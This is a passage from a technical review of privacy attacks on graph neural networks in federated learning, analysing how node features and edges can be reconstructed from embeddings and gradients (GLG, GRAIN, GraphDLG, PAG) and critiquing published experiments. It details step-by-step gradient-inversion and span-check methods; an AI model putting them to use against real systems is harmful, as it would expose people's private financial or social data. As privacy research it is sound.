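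Even a GIN with perfectly injective layers gives identical embeddings to nodes with identical surroundings. If every account has the same features, an account in a ring of six gets the same embedding as one in a triangle, because at every layer each has two neighbours with the same vector as its own. This does little to protect features, because injective layers that keep a node's own vector distinct can give two nodes the same embedding only if their own features match. The embedding still hides which graph the node is in and, after one layer, which neighbour has which features. Plain averaging, by contrast, gives all accounts in the triangle the same embedding even when their features differ.

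### When the protection weakens

In the table, "derived" means that the effect follows from the equations, and "tested" means that someone has measured it.

| Condition | What the attacker gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few neighbours | Fewer unknowns in each mixture | Derived, and tested on GNN embeddings by Guo and colleagues, whose attack had higher errors for larger neighbourhoods |
| Neighbours already known | It can subtract their share | Derived |
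| Known edges | It can write down M | Derived; the tests by El Mrini and colleagues assume it |
| Many embeddings | More equations for the same unknowns | Derived, and tested on repeated averaging without a GNN |
| Repeated releases, changing edges | New mixtures of the same features | Derived |
| Repeated releases, changing weights | More outputs from the same mixture | Derived |

Counting neighbours can miss leaks that arise when these conditions combine. *FedGAT* (2024), a federated method for networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour, claims that no individual's features leak as long as a node has more than one neighbour at other clients. Yao and colleagues likewise single out the case of a lone neighbour in FedGCN. But suppose one of a bank's customers deals with accounts p and q at other banks, and another deals with p, q and r. If the bank receives the sum of the neighbours'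 features for each customer, it can subtract the first sum from the second to get r's features exactly, even though both customers have more than one neighbour at other banks. A safe rule therefore has to consider together all the sums that a client receives.

Hiding the edges can make such calculations ambiguous. In the chain, the attacker received the averages 6, 6 and 4. Without the graph, it might suppose that a deals only with b and that c deals with nobody. Those edges would fit the same averages but make c equal to 4, when its true value is 6. But a bank already knows the transfers that involve its own customers, and Wu and colleagues show that embeddings alone can reveal many edges.

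El Mrini and colleagues tested what an attacker can learn from many observations of gossip averaging, in which participants repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. The attacker knows the averaging weights and sees what its direct neighbours send in every round, so each message gives it another equation involving the participants' values. On random graphs and Facebook friendship networks, a single attacker could often reconstruct the values of many participants it had no direct connection to. Attackers with more connections tended to reconstruct the values of a larger share of participants (rank correlation 0.94).

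An extension of the attack targets decentralised training, where participants mix model updates. In a chain of 31 participants with the attacker at one end, it recovered informative versions of training images from as far as 28 steps away, so repeated mixing is not a dependable defence. But gossip averaging is easier to attack than a GNN, because the first messages contain the neighbours' raw values and there is no W or φ to undo.

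El Mrini and colleagues also suggest that a changing network might leak more than a fixed one. In the triangle, for example, two successive embeddings of account a can reveal b's value. At first, a's embedding is 6, so the three values add up to 18. If a stops dealing with b, its next embedding is 8, the average of a and c, so a + c = 16 and b must be 2. This works only if the attacker knows which edge disappeared and the features stay the same between releases. Random sampling of neighbours also changes the mixture from one release to the next, but the attacker may not know which neighbours the system sampled.

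New weights at the first layer give the attacker more equations for the same aggregated vector, which can make up for a narrow W but cannot separate a node from its neighbours. The FedGCN layer has 16 outputs per release, so without φ, 90 releases of a Cora paper's embedding would provide 1,440 equations for its 1,433 aggregated features. Weights change slowly during training, so many of these equations would be nearly identical, and solving them would again amplify small errors. At the second layer, φ has already acted on each neighbour's vector, so new weights can also change how the neighbours' features combine and reveal some of what new edges would.

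## Tests of feature reconstruction from GNN embeddings

Equations for small graphs show what an attacker could recover in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how much a trained network hides in practice. Two groups published relevant experiments in 2026. Guo and colleagues searched for features that reproduce an account's embedding and concluded that aggregation offers some protection. Commey and colleagues trained a decoder on the embeddings of a similar system and partly recovered the features. The attacks in several other studies recover edges, start from gradients, or generate graphs that only resemble the originals, although the studies' titles suggest feature reconstruction.

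### A matching search on a money-laundering graph

Guo and colleagues ran their test on HI-Small, the simulated four-client network on which they also compared detectors. Banks cannot publish real transaction records, so the data come from a simulator that models banks and individuals and inserts laundering according to known patterns. The detectors had two layers and used either GIN or PNA, which runs several kinds of aggregation side by side. Both versions also used port numbers to distinguish counterparties. Guo and colleagues do not say which version they attacked.

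Guo and colleagues used their matching search as the attack, fitting a guess x′ to the target's final-layer embedding. They scored it by the mean squared error between x′ and the true features. Their baseline was the average distance between an account and the nearest 1% of accounts.

They ran the search with several sizes of one-hop and two-hop neighbourhood. Errors grew with neighbourhood size and were above the baseline in every configuration. They plotted the errors but did not list them. They infer that aggregated embeddings resist attribute inference better than "raw or lightly processed features" do.

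No experiment is needed to show that embeddings protect better than raw features if reconstruction is imperfect, because a recipient of raw features already has them. Showing that embeddings also protect better than lightly processed features requires a comparison that Guo and colleagues did not run. They could have attacked the neighbourhood sums that FedGCN shares, or the output of a network with the same weights and aggregation but no φ. Their experiments also include no trained decoder, no gradient attack and no breakdown by an account's number of counterparties.

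### What the nearest-1% distance measures

One per cent of HI-Small is about 5,150 accounts, so the baseline is the average distance from an account to the 5,150 accounts most similar to it. Like the nearest-record baseline, it depends on the target's true features, so an attack can do worse than the baseline and still reveal a great deal.

Suppose each account has a single feature, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Guessing 50 for everyone gives an average error of 25. For an account in the middle of the range, the nearest 1% of accounts lie within 0.5, at an average distance of 0.25. An attack with a typical error of 5 is off by twenty times that distance, so these embeddings would look resistant by Guo and colleagues' criterion, even though the attack is five times as accurate as guessing 50.

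The baseline is easier to beat when accounts have many features. In the one-feature example, the nearest 1% are about 1% as far away as accounts in general. If the accounts evenly filled a ball in ten dimensions, the nearest 1% to the centre would be 63% as far away as accounts in general, and an attack that could not get that close would have learned much less. Guo and colleagues do not say which features the accounts have or how many, so readers cannot tell how hard the baseline was to beat. If more than 5,150 other accounts have exactly the target's features, the baseline for that target is zero and no attack can beat it.

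The attack's error and the baseline distance may also be in different units. Guo and colleagues squared the error and averaged it over the features, but they do not say whether they did the same with the distance. If they did not, the comparison could favour either the attack or the defence, depending on the scale of the features. For example, if an attack gets each of four features wrong by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01 but the straight-line distance is 0.2. If it gets each wrong by 3, the mean squared error is 9 but the distance is 6.

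Guessing each feature's average would be a more useful baseline, because a search that beat it would show that the embeddings leak feature information, even if it missed the nearest-1% mark.

### Why larger neighbourhoods gave larger errors

Guo and colleagues argue that the error rises because embeddings that aggregate more nodes are harder to reconstruct. This is plausible, but their search can exaggerate the effect.

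If a linear layer is wide, has known weights and weights every node equally, an attacker can recover the sum of the target's features and its neighbours'. Suppose each node is an account with one value, the average across all accounts is 6, and the attacker knows every neighbour's value except one. Subtracting the known values from the sum leaves 20 for the target and the unknown neighbour together. A search that fills in the average for the neighbour has to set the target to 14 to match the embedding. But the attacker has no reason to assign the whole excess over the average to the target, so 10 for each is a better guess.

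The table gives the expected squared error of both methods when accounts are independent and have the same spread of values. An attacker who ignored the embedding and guessed the average would get an error of 1.

| Unknown neighbours | Exact match, with averages filled in | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

With k unknown neighbours, the exact match has an error of k and the even split has an error of k/(k + 1). No estimate from the same sum has a lower average error than the even split. With ten unknown neighbours, the matching search has ten times the error of guessing the average, although the embedding still contains a little information about the target. Guo and colleagues' attacker knows only some of the accounts at other clients, so its search could fail in this way. A penalty for implausible features would move the answer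 towards the even split.

The last row also partly supports their conclusion. When ten neighbours are unknown, even the best estimate removes only 9% of the error, so one embedding of a busy account reveals little about it unless the attacker has other information, such as that a feature is binary. However, only unknown neighbours give this protection. If a bank's own customer is the target's only counterparty, the first row of the table applies, and the bank can recover the target's value exactly from a one-layer embedding of this kind.

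Even when the attacker knows every neighbour's features, a search for the target's features can stop too early. When a layer averages, the target's share of the result shrinks as the neighbourhood grows, so changing x′ moves the embedding less. With a step size of 1, 100 steps of plain gradient descent on the squared difference between two averages remove more than 99.9% of the starting error if the target has 4 neighbours, but only about 2% if it has 100. The embedding determines the target's features in both cases, so the attacker only needs larger steps or more of them. The example does not carry over directly to GIN, where the target keeps a fixed weight.

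Guo and colleagues report the error in the features but not how closely the final guess's embedding matched the target embedding, which would help explain the failures. A close match with wrong features would mean that several inputs fit the embedding. A poor match would mean that the search got stuck or that wrong values for the neighbours kept it from succeeding, in which case a better attack might recover more.

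The neighbourhood sizes in the test are also little help in telling which accounts are exposed, because they appear to be limits on how many neighbours the system samples at each hop. With 5.1 million transfers in the network, an average account takes part in about 20, and some of those are repeated deals with the same counterparty. Raising the one-hop limit from 50 to 100 changes nothing for an account with three counterparties. Guo and colleagues would have to report the errors for such accounts separately to show whether they are easier to reconstruct.

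Their own measurements suggest that some accounts' embeddings are far more isolated than others. After they scaled every embedding to length 1, half of the accounts had at least 50 others within a distance of 0.053. For the most isolated account, the 50th-nearest embedding was 0.89 away, about 17 times as far. An isolated embedding leaves an attacker with fewer candidates, and an average error could hide successful attacks on such accounts. These distances also set the scale for the system's noise guarantee, a separate safeguard from aggregation.

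### A decoder on similar embeddings

Commey and colleagues' decoder avoids several of these difficulties because it does not have to fill in neighbours and learns from examples how much of an embedding to attribute to the target node. Its R² was 0.32.

In the equal-share example, the even split has an R² of 1/(k + 1), which is 0.33 with two unknown neighbours. The decoder therefore does roughly as well as an attacker would if each embedding mixed the target with two unknown neighbours and hid nothing else. Real accounts are not independent and the network is not linear, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The average could also hide differences in how much each feature leaks. If the features all have the same variance, a decoder that recovers a third of them perfectly and guesses the mean for the rest also scores 0.33. Having a third of their features exposed exactly may matter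 more to a customer than having all of them exposed imprecisely.

The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they use different data, networks and scores. The decoder is better evidence on whether embeddings leak node features, because it used the embeddings successfully, while the matching search may have failed for reasons unrelated to them. Training a decoder on HI-Small would test Guo and colleagues' conclusion more directly.

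An attacker could also use several embeddings at once, as Li and colleagues' decoder does for a whole graph. Guo and colleagues' search uses only one embedding of one account, although their honest-but-curious attacker would see much more.

### Studies that recover edges

Outside these experiments, researchers have mostly attacked the edges of graphs, as Zhou and colleagues conclude in their survey. They also point out that edges can expose private social ties. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could target either the adjacency matrix A or the features X, but defines a graph reconstruction attack as one that recovers A. A paper that reports successful "graph reconstruction" may therefore contain no evidence about features.

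*An Empirical Evaluation of the Data Leakage in Federated Graph Learning*, a 2024 IEEE journal article by Jinyin Chen, Minying Ma and colleagues, considers the theft of both structure and attributes from embeddings or gradients. *Link Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, by Zari, Xu and colleagues, describes the first paper's attack on embeddings. The attacker is the server, which already knows part of the target graph and uses that part to train a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into vectors and then rebuilds the graph from them. The server then predicts links from the embeddings it receives. Zari and colleagues object that knowing part of the graph makes the attack more powerful but less practical.

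Predicting links is easier than reconstructing features. Linked nodes tend to have similar embeddings, partly because aggregation mixes each node's features into the other's embedding. An attacker can therefore guess that two accounts deal with each other by comparing their embeddings, even if they cannot recover an age or a balance from either one. Successful link prediction shows that embeddings carry private information, but it does not measure how accurately the features can be reconstructed.

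Some of the same researchers describe a more aggressive attack in *Double Whammy* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts attributes among the private data that the attacker wants. A malicious client alters the features of its own nodes so that the jointly trained model gives linked nodes more similar outputs. It then queries the model for two nodes' class probabilities, which are the model's final outputs, computes eight measures of the distance between them, and predicts whether the nodes share a link. The attack's best AUC was above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. That figure measures the recovery of links, not attributes, and the attack doesn't use embeddings.

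Research on feature inference has focused on models that don't use graphs. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) lists attacks on logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks, and also covers Ye and colleagues' search for binary features. Zari and colleagues cite that search too, but their own attacks on GNNs target edges.

The system that Zari and colleagues study would suit a test of feature reconstruction. A social network company holds the graph and some user features, and it sends the server an embedding for every user, so the server has many overlapping mixtures of features. Unlike a bank in Guo and colleagues' system, the server would have to reconstruct the features without the network's weights, and probably without the edges.

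### Neighbour generators

Some federated systems avoid exchanging embeddings by having each client generate substitutes for the neighbours it cannot see. In FedSage+, one of the systems Guo and colleagues used for comparison, a neighbour generator uses the client's own part of the graph to predict how many neighbours are missing and what features they have. The clients train the generator together by sharing gradients.

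*Is Sharing Neighbor Generator in Federated Graph Learning Safe?* (2024) presents an attack, PAG, that reconstructs node features. The attacker, one of the participants, uses gradient inversion, adjusting a guess at the victim's features until the neighbor generator's gradients match those the attacker received. The generator is a promising target because it predicts other clients' node features, so the gradients that correct its predictions depend directly on those features.

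PAG then uses the recovered features to find links. The attacker trains a link predictor on its own part of the graph and applies it to the reconstructed nodes. Most attacks on GNNs assume that the attacker has features or embeddings and wants the edges. Here the attacker gets the features from the reconstruction attack, so a leak of features can also expose relationships.

The study warns that designers have neglected the risks of sharing both node embeddings and generators. PAG's success is a reason to doubt that neighbour generators are a safer replacement for embeddings, but PAG works from gradients, so its success does not show how much an embedding reveals.

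The same limit applies to two more recent attacks. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recovers both the graph and its node features exactly from the gradients of GCNs and of graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. *GraphDLG* (2026) also studies what gradients leak in federated graph learning.

### Generated graphs that resemble the originals

In June 2026, *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, by Adebayo Keji and Sayanton Dibbo, introduced an attack that does start from embeddings. It targets models that classify whole graphs, such as a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against HIV. Each embedding therefore represents an entire molecule rather than a single node.

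The attacker can query the classifier and obtain its intermediate embeddings, and has graphs from the same distribution as the target's. It trains a generator to produce a graph from an embedding, a label and random noise, along with a discriminator that the generator learns to fool. Keji and Dibbo call this the embedding-label conditioned attack. They also test a version that receives a graph and its predicted label instead of an embedding.

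They used two collections of molecules, NCI1 with 4,110 graphs and AIDS with 2,000, and a collection of 1,113 proteins. They gave half of each collection to the target classifier and half to the attacker. They compared the attack with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, at three settings of Laplace noise. One of their scores is a Fréchet distance between graphs, where lower is better. Each cell below gives the average distance for the autoencoder, then for the embedding attack.

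| Dataset | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.50 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| AIDS | 9.5 / 7.0 | 7.4 / 8.1 | 8.8 / 4.2 |
| PROTEINS | 28.8 / 18.9 | 20.8 / 25.2 | 28.0 / 15.5 |

The attack had the lower distance in seven of the nine comparisons, but on AIDS and PROTEINS the spread of the results was about as large as the averages. On PROTEINS at the lowest noise setting, the attack's distance was 18.9 ± 21.2 and the autoencoder's was 28.8 ± 31.1. These two datasets therefore give weak support for ranking one attack above the other, though Keji and Dibbo conclude that GNNs are highly vulnerable.

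More importantly for feature reconstruction, the scores measure how much the generated graphs resemble real ones. The other three are a distance based on shortest paths, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and a graph-similarity score. None of the scores compares a particular node's reconstructed features with its true ones. If three accounts have the values 10, 2 and 6, and an attack assigns them 2, 6 and 10, the two distributions are identical even though the attack is wrong about every account.

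Keji and Dibbo's general description of the generator treats node features as an optional input and the adjacency matrix as the output. They also tested the attack on graphs from the attacker's own half of the data, so the scores do not measure how well it recovers the classifier's training graphs. A random real molecule from that half would be a useful baseline, because it would statistically resemble the target's molecules but contain nothing leaked from an embedding. To test feature reconstruction, they would have to match each generated atom with a real one before comparing their features.

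### What each test can and cannot show

| Study | What the attack starts from | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One node's final-layer embedding and some of the other nodes | A simple matching search misses the nearest-1% mark, and its error rises with neighbourhood size | Whether a decoder would succeed, what φ contributes, or how exposed accounts with few counterparties are |
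| Commey and colleagues | Node embeddings from a two-layer GraphSAGE network | A decoder recovers features better than guessing their averages | How much φ, W and aggregation each hide |
| Li and colleagues | The smoothed vectors of all nodes, and the edges | A decoder that knows the graph can undo much of the smoothing | How well it would work on embeddings from a federated system |
| The 2024 IEEE study's link attack | Node embeddings and part of the target graph | A server can predict links from embeddings | How accurately a server could reconstruct features |
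| *Is Sharing Neighbor Generator in Federated Graph Learning Safe?* | Gradients of a shared neighbour generator | Sharing a generator can expose node features | Whether sharing embeddings exposes them |
| Keji and Dibbo | The embedding and label of a whole graph | Generated graphs can resemble real ones | Whether the attacker recovered any given node's features |

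## Whether embeddings leak less than gradients

For a single node, the gradient of a network's first layer usually leaks more than the node's embedding, because the gradient contains a scaled copy of the layer's input. When a client trains on many nodes at once, the embeddings can leak more, because the client adds the nodes' gradients together before sending them but releases a separate embedding for each node. Published attacks on GNN gradients have recovered some features almost perfectly, mostly from single nodes and small graphs.

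### Why a gradient contains the input

Before it applies φ, a layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is its input and b is the bias, a vector of learned constants. Let L be the training error, and let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which L changes as $z_i$ changes. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount ε raises $z_i$ by $\varepsilon x_j$, so L changes by $\varepsilon \delta_i x_j$. Raising $b_i$ by ε changes L by $\varepsilon \delta_i$. The two gradients are therefore

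$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

Row i of the weight gradient is x multiplied by $\delta_i$, and entry i of the bias gradient is $\delta_i$. Dividing the row by the entry gives x.

In the small layer from the earlier examples, W has the rows (1, −2) and (1, 1), and the true average (3, 2) gives the embedding (0, 5). The averages (2.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 3.5) give the same embedding, so the embedding alone can't identify the true one. Suppose L rises by 0.4 for each unit added to the second output. The first output is negative before ReLU, so small changes to it don't affect L, and δ is (0, 0.4). The second row of the weight gradient is then (1.2, 0.8), and dividing it by 0.4 recovers the true average, (3, 2).

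This calculation doesn't use W, and it works for any φ as long as at least one entry of δ is not zero. It also works when the layer is narrow. The Cora layer in the FedGCN experiments reduces 1,433 word features to 16 numbers, but its weight gradient has 16 rows of 1,433 numbers, and for a single input each non-zero row is a scaled copy of the input. If the layer has no bias, the attacker still learns the proportions between the features, which is enough to identify every word in a single paper's raw word list.

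### What the division returns in a GNN

In a GCN layer, the input x to the weight matrix W is a weighted sum of the node's features and its neighbours', so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns that sum. An attacker with the gradient therefore doesn't have to invert W or the non-linearity φ, and only aggregation still protects the node's features.

The common version of GraphSAGE with separate weights computes $\phi(W_1 m + W_2 x_v + b)$, where $m$ is the average of the neighbours' features and $x_v$ is the node's own features. The gradients of the two weight matrices are $\delta m^\top$ and $\delta x_v^\top$, so the attacker can recover $m$ and $x_v$ separately. In the triangle of accounts with values 10, 2 and 6, account a's gradient gives its own value, 10, and its neighbours' average, 4. The attacker needs only one output to separate $m$ and $x_v$ using gradients,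 but generally needs at least twice as many outputs as features to separate them using an embedding.

*Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* proves both results for the gradient that passes through one node's vector. In a two-layer network, however, the first layer also processes the target's neighbours, because the second layer needs their vectors. The first layer's gradient is then a sum of several products. If two inputs (3, 2) and (1, 4) have errors of 0.4 and 0.1 at one output, the division gives (2.6, 2.4), which matches neither input. With errors of 0.1 and 0.3 at another output, it gives (1.5, 3.5). An attacker then needs a search or some way to test candidate inputs.

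### GLG: searching for features that reproduce the gradient

*Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, adapts the matching search to graphs in an attack called Graph Leakage from Gradients (GLG). The attacker first identifies the target's label from the signs in the last layer's gradient, because the usual classification loss gives a negative error for the true class and a positive error for all the others. The attacker then builds a dummy graph with random features, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the features until the dummy gradient points in the same direction as the real one.

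If the edges are unknown, the attacker also assigns each possible edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers during the search. Two penalties favour graphs with few edges and with similar features on linked nodes. After the search, the attacker includes each edge with a probability equal to its number.

The main tests used two-layer networks with 100 hidden units and random, untrained weights. In the first test, the attacker received one node's gradient and knew nothing about the graph, so it started from a tree in which each node had degree 10. The table shows the normalised root error for 20 nodes from each dataset, on a scale where a guess of all zeros would score 1.

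| Dataset | GraphSAGE, mean | GraphSAGE, lowest | GCN, mean | GCN, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 0.0028 | 0.0008 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Facebook pages | 0.0026 | 0.0006 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| GitHub developers | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| OGB-Arxiv papers | 0.0044 | 0.0015 | 4.28 | 3.25 |

GLG recovered the GraphSAGE nodes almost perfectly, as expected from the algebra. It failed on average for the GCN, although the lowest errors on the first three datasets show that some nodes were still exposed. According to the paper, the attack did worse on the GCN because it recovered only the aggregated features.

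That can't be the whole explanation for the random graphs. Their nodes have four neighbours on average and independent features, so an attacker who knew only the target's mixture would have an error of roughly 0.9. GLG's average was 0.54, which suggests that it also extracted information from the neighbours' mixtures. The reconstruction error for the GCN on GitHub fell as the hidden layer widened, so a designer who widens a GCN to make it more accurate may expose more of its training data.

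GLG has seven attacker settings. In two of them, the attacker knows the features and tries to recover the edges. The table gives the mean feature error for the other five, first on Facebook and then on GitHub.

| What the attacker receives | What else it knows | GraphSAGE | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node's gradient | Nothing | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.81 / 1.27 |
| A separate gradient for each node in a subgraph | The edges | 0.00007 / 0.00009 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
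| A separate gradient for each node in a subgraph | Nothing | 0.002 / 0.002 | 1.39 / 0.58 |
| One gradient for a whole graph | The edges | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| One gradient for a whole graph | Nothing | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.61 |

An attacker who has a separate gradient for every node and knows the edges can recover all the mixtures and solve for the individual features, and the GCN's errors fall below 0.1. Clients in ordinary federated learning have no reason to send gradients in this form. The last two rows show more realistic settings, where even GraphSAGE gives its inputs some protection.

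The attacker's error also depends on where its search starts. On one collection of molecules, an attacker with a whole-graph GraphSAGE gradient and no other information had an error of 0.66 when it started from random features and 0.01 when it started with every feature and every possible edge set to 0.2.

### What happens in larger batches

A client averages the gradients over a batch, the group of examples it processes before updating its weights, so an attacker has to separate the examples as well as recover them. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* concludes that its attack can reconstruct private data accurately even from batches of 50, but its results only partly support this. With GraphSAGE, the mean error for batches of 50 was 0.04 on random graphs but 1.32 on GitHub, which is worse than guessing zeros. For batches of 5 on GitHub, it was 0.28. The Facebook figures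 can't be used as evidence, because the lowest errors listed for batches of 20 and 50 are higher than the means, which is impossible.

These figures come from a plain search that is not adapted to batches, and stronger methods exist for other kinds of network. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that lets an honest-but-curious attacker recover batches of more than one example exactly. Batching makes the attack harder, but a small batch gives only weak protection.

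### GRAIN: testing candidate nodes and joining them up

GRAIN, the attack by Drencheva and colleagues, exploits features that can take only a limited set of values. For each output of a layer, the weight gradient is a linear combination of all the nodes' input vectors. If these gradients are varied enough to separate the nodes, any vector that is not a linear combination of them cannot belong to the graph.

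Suppose a graph has two nodes with the binary feature vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient for one output might be 0.2 times the first vector plus 0.3 times the second, which is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The gradient for another might be 0.1 times the first minus 0.1 times the second, which is (0.1, −0.1, 0). In both gradients, the third number is the sum of the first two. Of the eight possible binary vectors, only the two true ones and (0, 0, 0), which always passes, have this property. Drencheva and colleagues call testing candidate vectors this way a span check.

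The attacker is a server that knows the model's weights and receives the gradient of one graph. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the span check on possible feature vectors. A CiteSeer paper has 3,703 binary features, far too many for the attacker to try every combination, so it checks a few features at a time and drops partial vectors that already fail.
2. It attaches the surviving nodes to one another to form every possible one-hop neighbourhood. For each, it calculates the first-layer embedding of the central node and checks it against the second layer's gradient.
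3. It joins the surviving neighbourhoods into larger ones and checks those against the next layer's gradient.
4. It assembles the pieces into a complete graph and calculates that graph's gradient. If this matches the gradient it received, it stops. Otherwise it goes back and tries a different combination.

Drencheva and colleagues tested GRAIN on two-layer networks with 300 hidden units. The data were Tox21 molecules and small subgraphs of the CiteSeer citation network and the Pokec social network, most with fewer than 30 nodes. The table shows the percentage of graphs for which GRAIN recovered every feature and edge. GAT stands for graph attention network.

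| Data | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 68 | 75 |
| CiteSeer | 20 | 61 |
| Pokec | 15 | 79 |

The older search attacks used for comparison never recovered more than 2% of the graphs exactly, even when Drencheva and colleagues gave them the edges.

The GCN is harder to attack than the GAT because its aggregation can make the blends too similar. In the triangle of accounts, every blend weights all three accounts equally, so the gradient reveals only their combined features, just as the embeddings do. A GAT learns uneven weights, which almost always keep the nodes distinguishable. The activation function matters much less. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, reduced the exact-recovery rate on Tox21 from 68% to 61%.

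GRAIN requires the graph to have fewer nodes than the layers have dimensions, because otherwise there are too few independent blends to separate the nodes. Its search also slows down quickly on larger graphs. Across three collections of molecules, GRAIN exactly recovered 82% of molecules with up to 15 atoms but only 5% of those with 26 or more, where many attempts ran past the 15-minute time limit.

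Third, the attack works best when each node's number of neighbours is one of its features. On CiteSeer with a GAT, omitting this feature lowered the exact-recovery rate from 61% to 32%. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* criticises GRAIN for assuming that the attacker has this information, but Drencheva and colleagues note that designers often include it. Training the model also helps the defender somewhat. On a pre-trained GCN, GRAIN recovered 49% of the Tox21 molecules exactly.

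The GLG study reports that its attack scored 98.7 on Tox21, on the measure that Drencheva and colleagues use for exact recovery. But GLG's feature error on that dataset was 0.76, so the score cannot mean that the attack recovered the molecules' features exactly. GRAIN remains the better evidence that a gradient can reveal a whole graph.

### GraphDLG: finding the edges first

*GraphDLG*, from January 2026, deals with the mixing of features and edges by recovering one after the other. The attacker eavesdrops on traffic between a client and the server while a GCN is being trained to classify whole graphs. The attacker sees the weights and the client's gradients, and also has some auxiliary graphs, which can be real or randomly generated.

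After the GCN layers, the model pools the node embeddings into one vector for the whole graph and passes it to a linear layer. The attacker divides that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives the pooled embedding exactly. A decoder trained on the auxiliary graphs then predicts the edges from this embedding. Finally, the attacker puts the predicted edges into formulas that relate each GCN layer's gradient to its input vectors, and solves linear equations layer by layer to obtain the node features.

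Solving for the features in closed form avoids a long search, but if the decoder predicts the wrong edges, the equations for the features will be wrong too. For some graphs, such as the triangle, the equations also have no unique solution. GraphDLG improved on earlier attacks by at least 25% in recovering edges, measured by AUC, but by only about 5% in recovering features, measured by mean squared error. These relative gains don't show how close the reconstructed features were to the true ones.

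GraphDLG's decoder is itself an embedding inversion attack that targets edges. The attacker gets the embedding from the gradient, then uses the rest of the gradient to recover more. An attacker can also recover a single node's embedding exactly if a linear layer with a bias classifies it, by dividing that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Anyone who receives such a node's full gradient therefore has everything the embedding contains. The reverse isn't true, because although a recipient with the embedding, the weights and the label can calculate the last layer's gradient, the first layer's gradient also depends on the original input.

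### Embeddings mix features, gradients mix nodes

Let S be the matrix of aggregated features for the nodes in a batch, with one row per node. In the matrix notation of FedGCN, the first-layer embeddings H and the gradient of W are

$$H = \phi(SW), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = S^\top \Delta,$$

where each row of Δ holds one node's errors. Multiplying by W blends the features of each node but keeps the nodes separate. Multiplying by Δ blends the nodes but keeps the features separate.

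Ignoring φ, an attacker who knows W can solve for a node's aggregated features from its embedding if the layer has at least as many independent outputs as there are features. Separating the nodes in a gradient instead requires at least as many independent outputs as there are nodes. Gradients therefore expose more than embeddings when a batch has few nodes and many features, and less when it has many nodes and few features.

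Cora papers, with 1,433 features each, are an example of the first kind, while a bank's accounts may be closer to the second. Suppose each account has 20 features, the layer has 64 outputs, and a batch contains 1,000 accounts. Even if ReLU sets half of an account's outputs to zero, its embedding will usually give the attacker about 32 equations for its 20 aggregated features. The gradient contains at most 64 independent combinations of the 1,000 accounts' aggregated features, too few to separate the accounts without further information.

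The attacker also knows less about how a gradient was mixed than about how an embedding was. A client in the systems of Guo and colleagues or Naman and Simmhan receives W but not Δ. GRAIN can work without Δ because its candidate features are discrete. Its span check would be much less useful for exact balances or other continuous features.

The size of a message is a poor guide to how much it leaks. For a batch of 50 Cora papers, the first-layer gradient contains 22,928 numbers, but these form only 16 weighted sums of all the papers' features. The embeddings contain 800 numbers in total, with a separate embedding for each paper.

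### Who receives which signal

In ordinary federated learning, the server may see each client's update separately, while the other clients see only the average. Gradient attacks such as GRAIN therefore apply mainly to a curious server. A curious bank participating as a client is more likely to learn about individual accounts from their embeddings than from gradients. The four clients in Guo and colleagues' system communicate every 32 training steps. If they average their weights on that schedule, a bank that subtracts its own contribution is left with the combined effect of 96 batches from the other three.

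This supports Guo and colleagues' view that gradients need less noise than embeddings, at least against other clients. It would be risky to extend that view to a server that sees individual updates, or to clients that each train on one small molecule at a time. GRAIN has recovered graphs with dozens of nodes from a single gradient, so mixing several nodes in a gradient is not enough to make it safe.

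| Setting | Signal likely to leak more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One node per gradient | Gradient | It contains a scaled copy of the layer's input |
| One small graph per gradient, with discrete features | Gradient | GRAIN can separate the nodes |
| Large batches, few features per node | Embedding | The gradient mixes more nodes than the layer can separate |
| The recipient sees only an average over clients | Embedding | Each embedding still belongs to one node |
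| Training has ended | Embedding | Clients no longer send gradients |

Designers can't always choose between sharing embeddings and sharing gradients. In Guo and colleagues' system, clients share both model weights and embeddings, so the embeddings add to whatever the weight updates already leak. In vertical federated learning, the passive parties send embeddings but keep the gradients of their own weights to themselves, so protecting the embeddings matters more.

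### The missing direct comparison

None of the attacks described so far includes a measured comparison of embeddings and gradients on the same model and data, with the same attacker. The 2024 IEEE study by Jinyin Chen and colleagues covers both signals, but its attack on embeddings predicts links. *DG-CoLearn* (2026), a system for joint training on changing graphs, also considers attacks on both, but argues that they do not apply directly to its design, partly because it does not count the server as an attacker. That argument does not show which signal leaks more.

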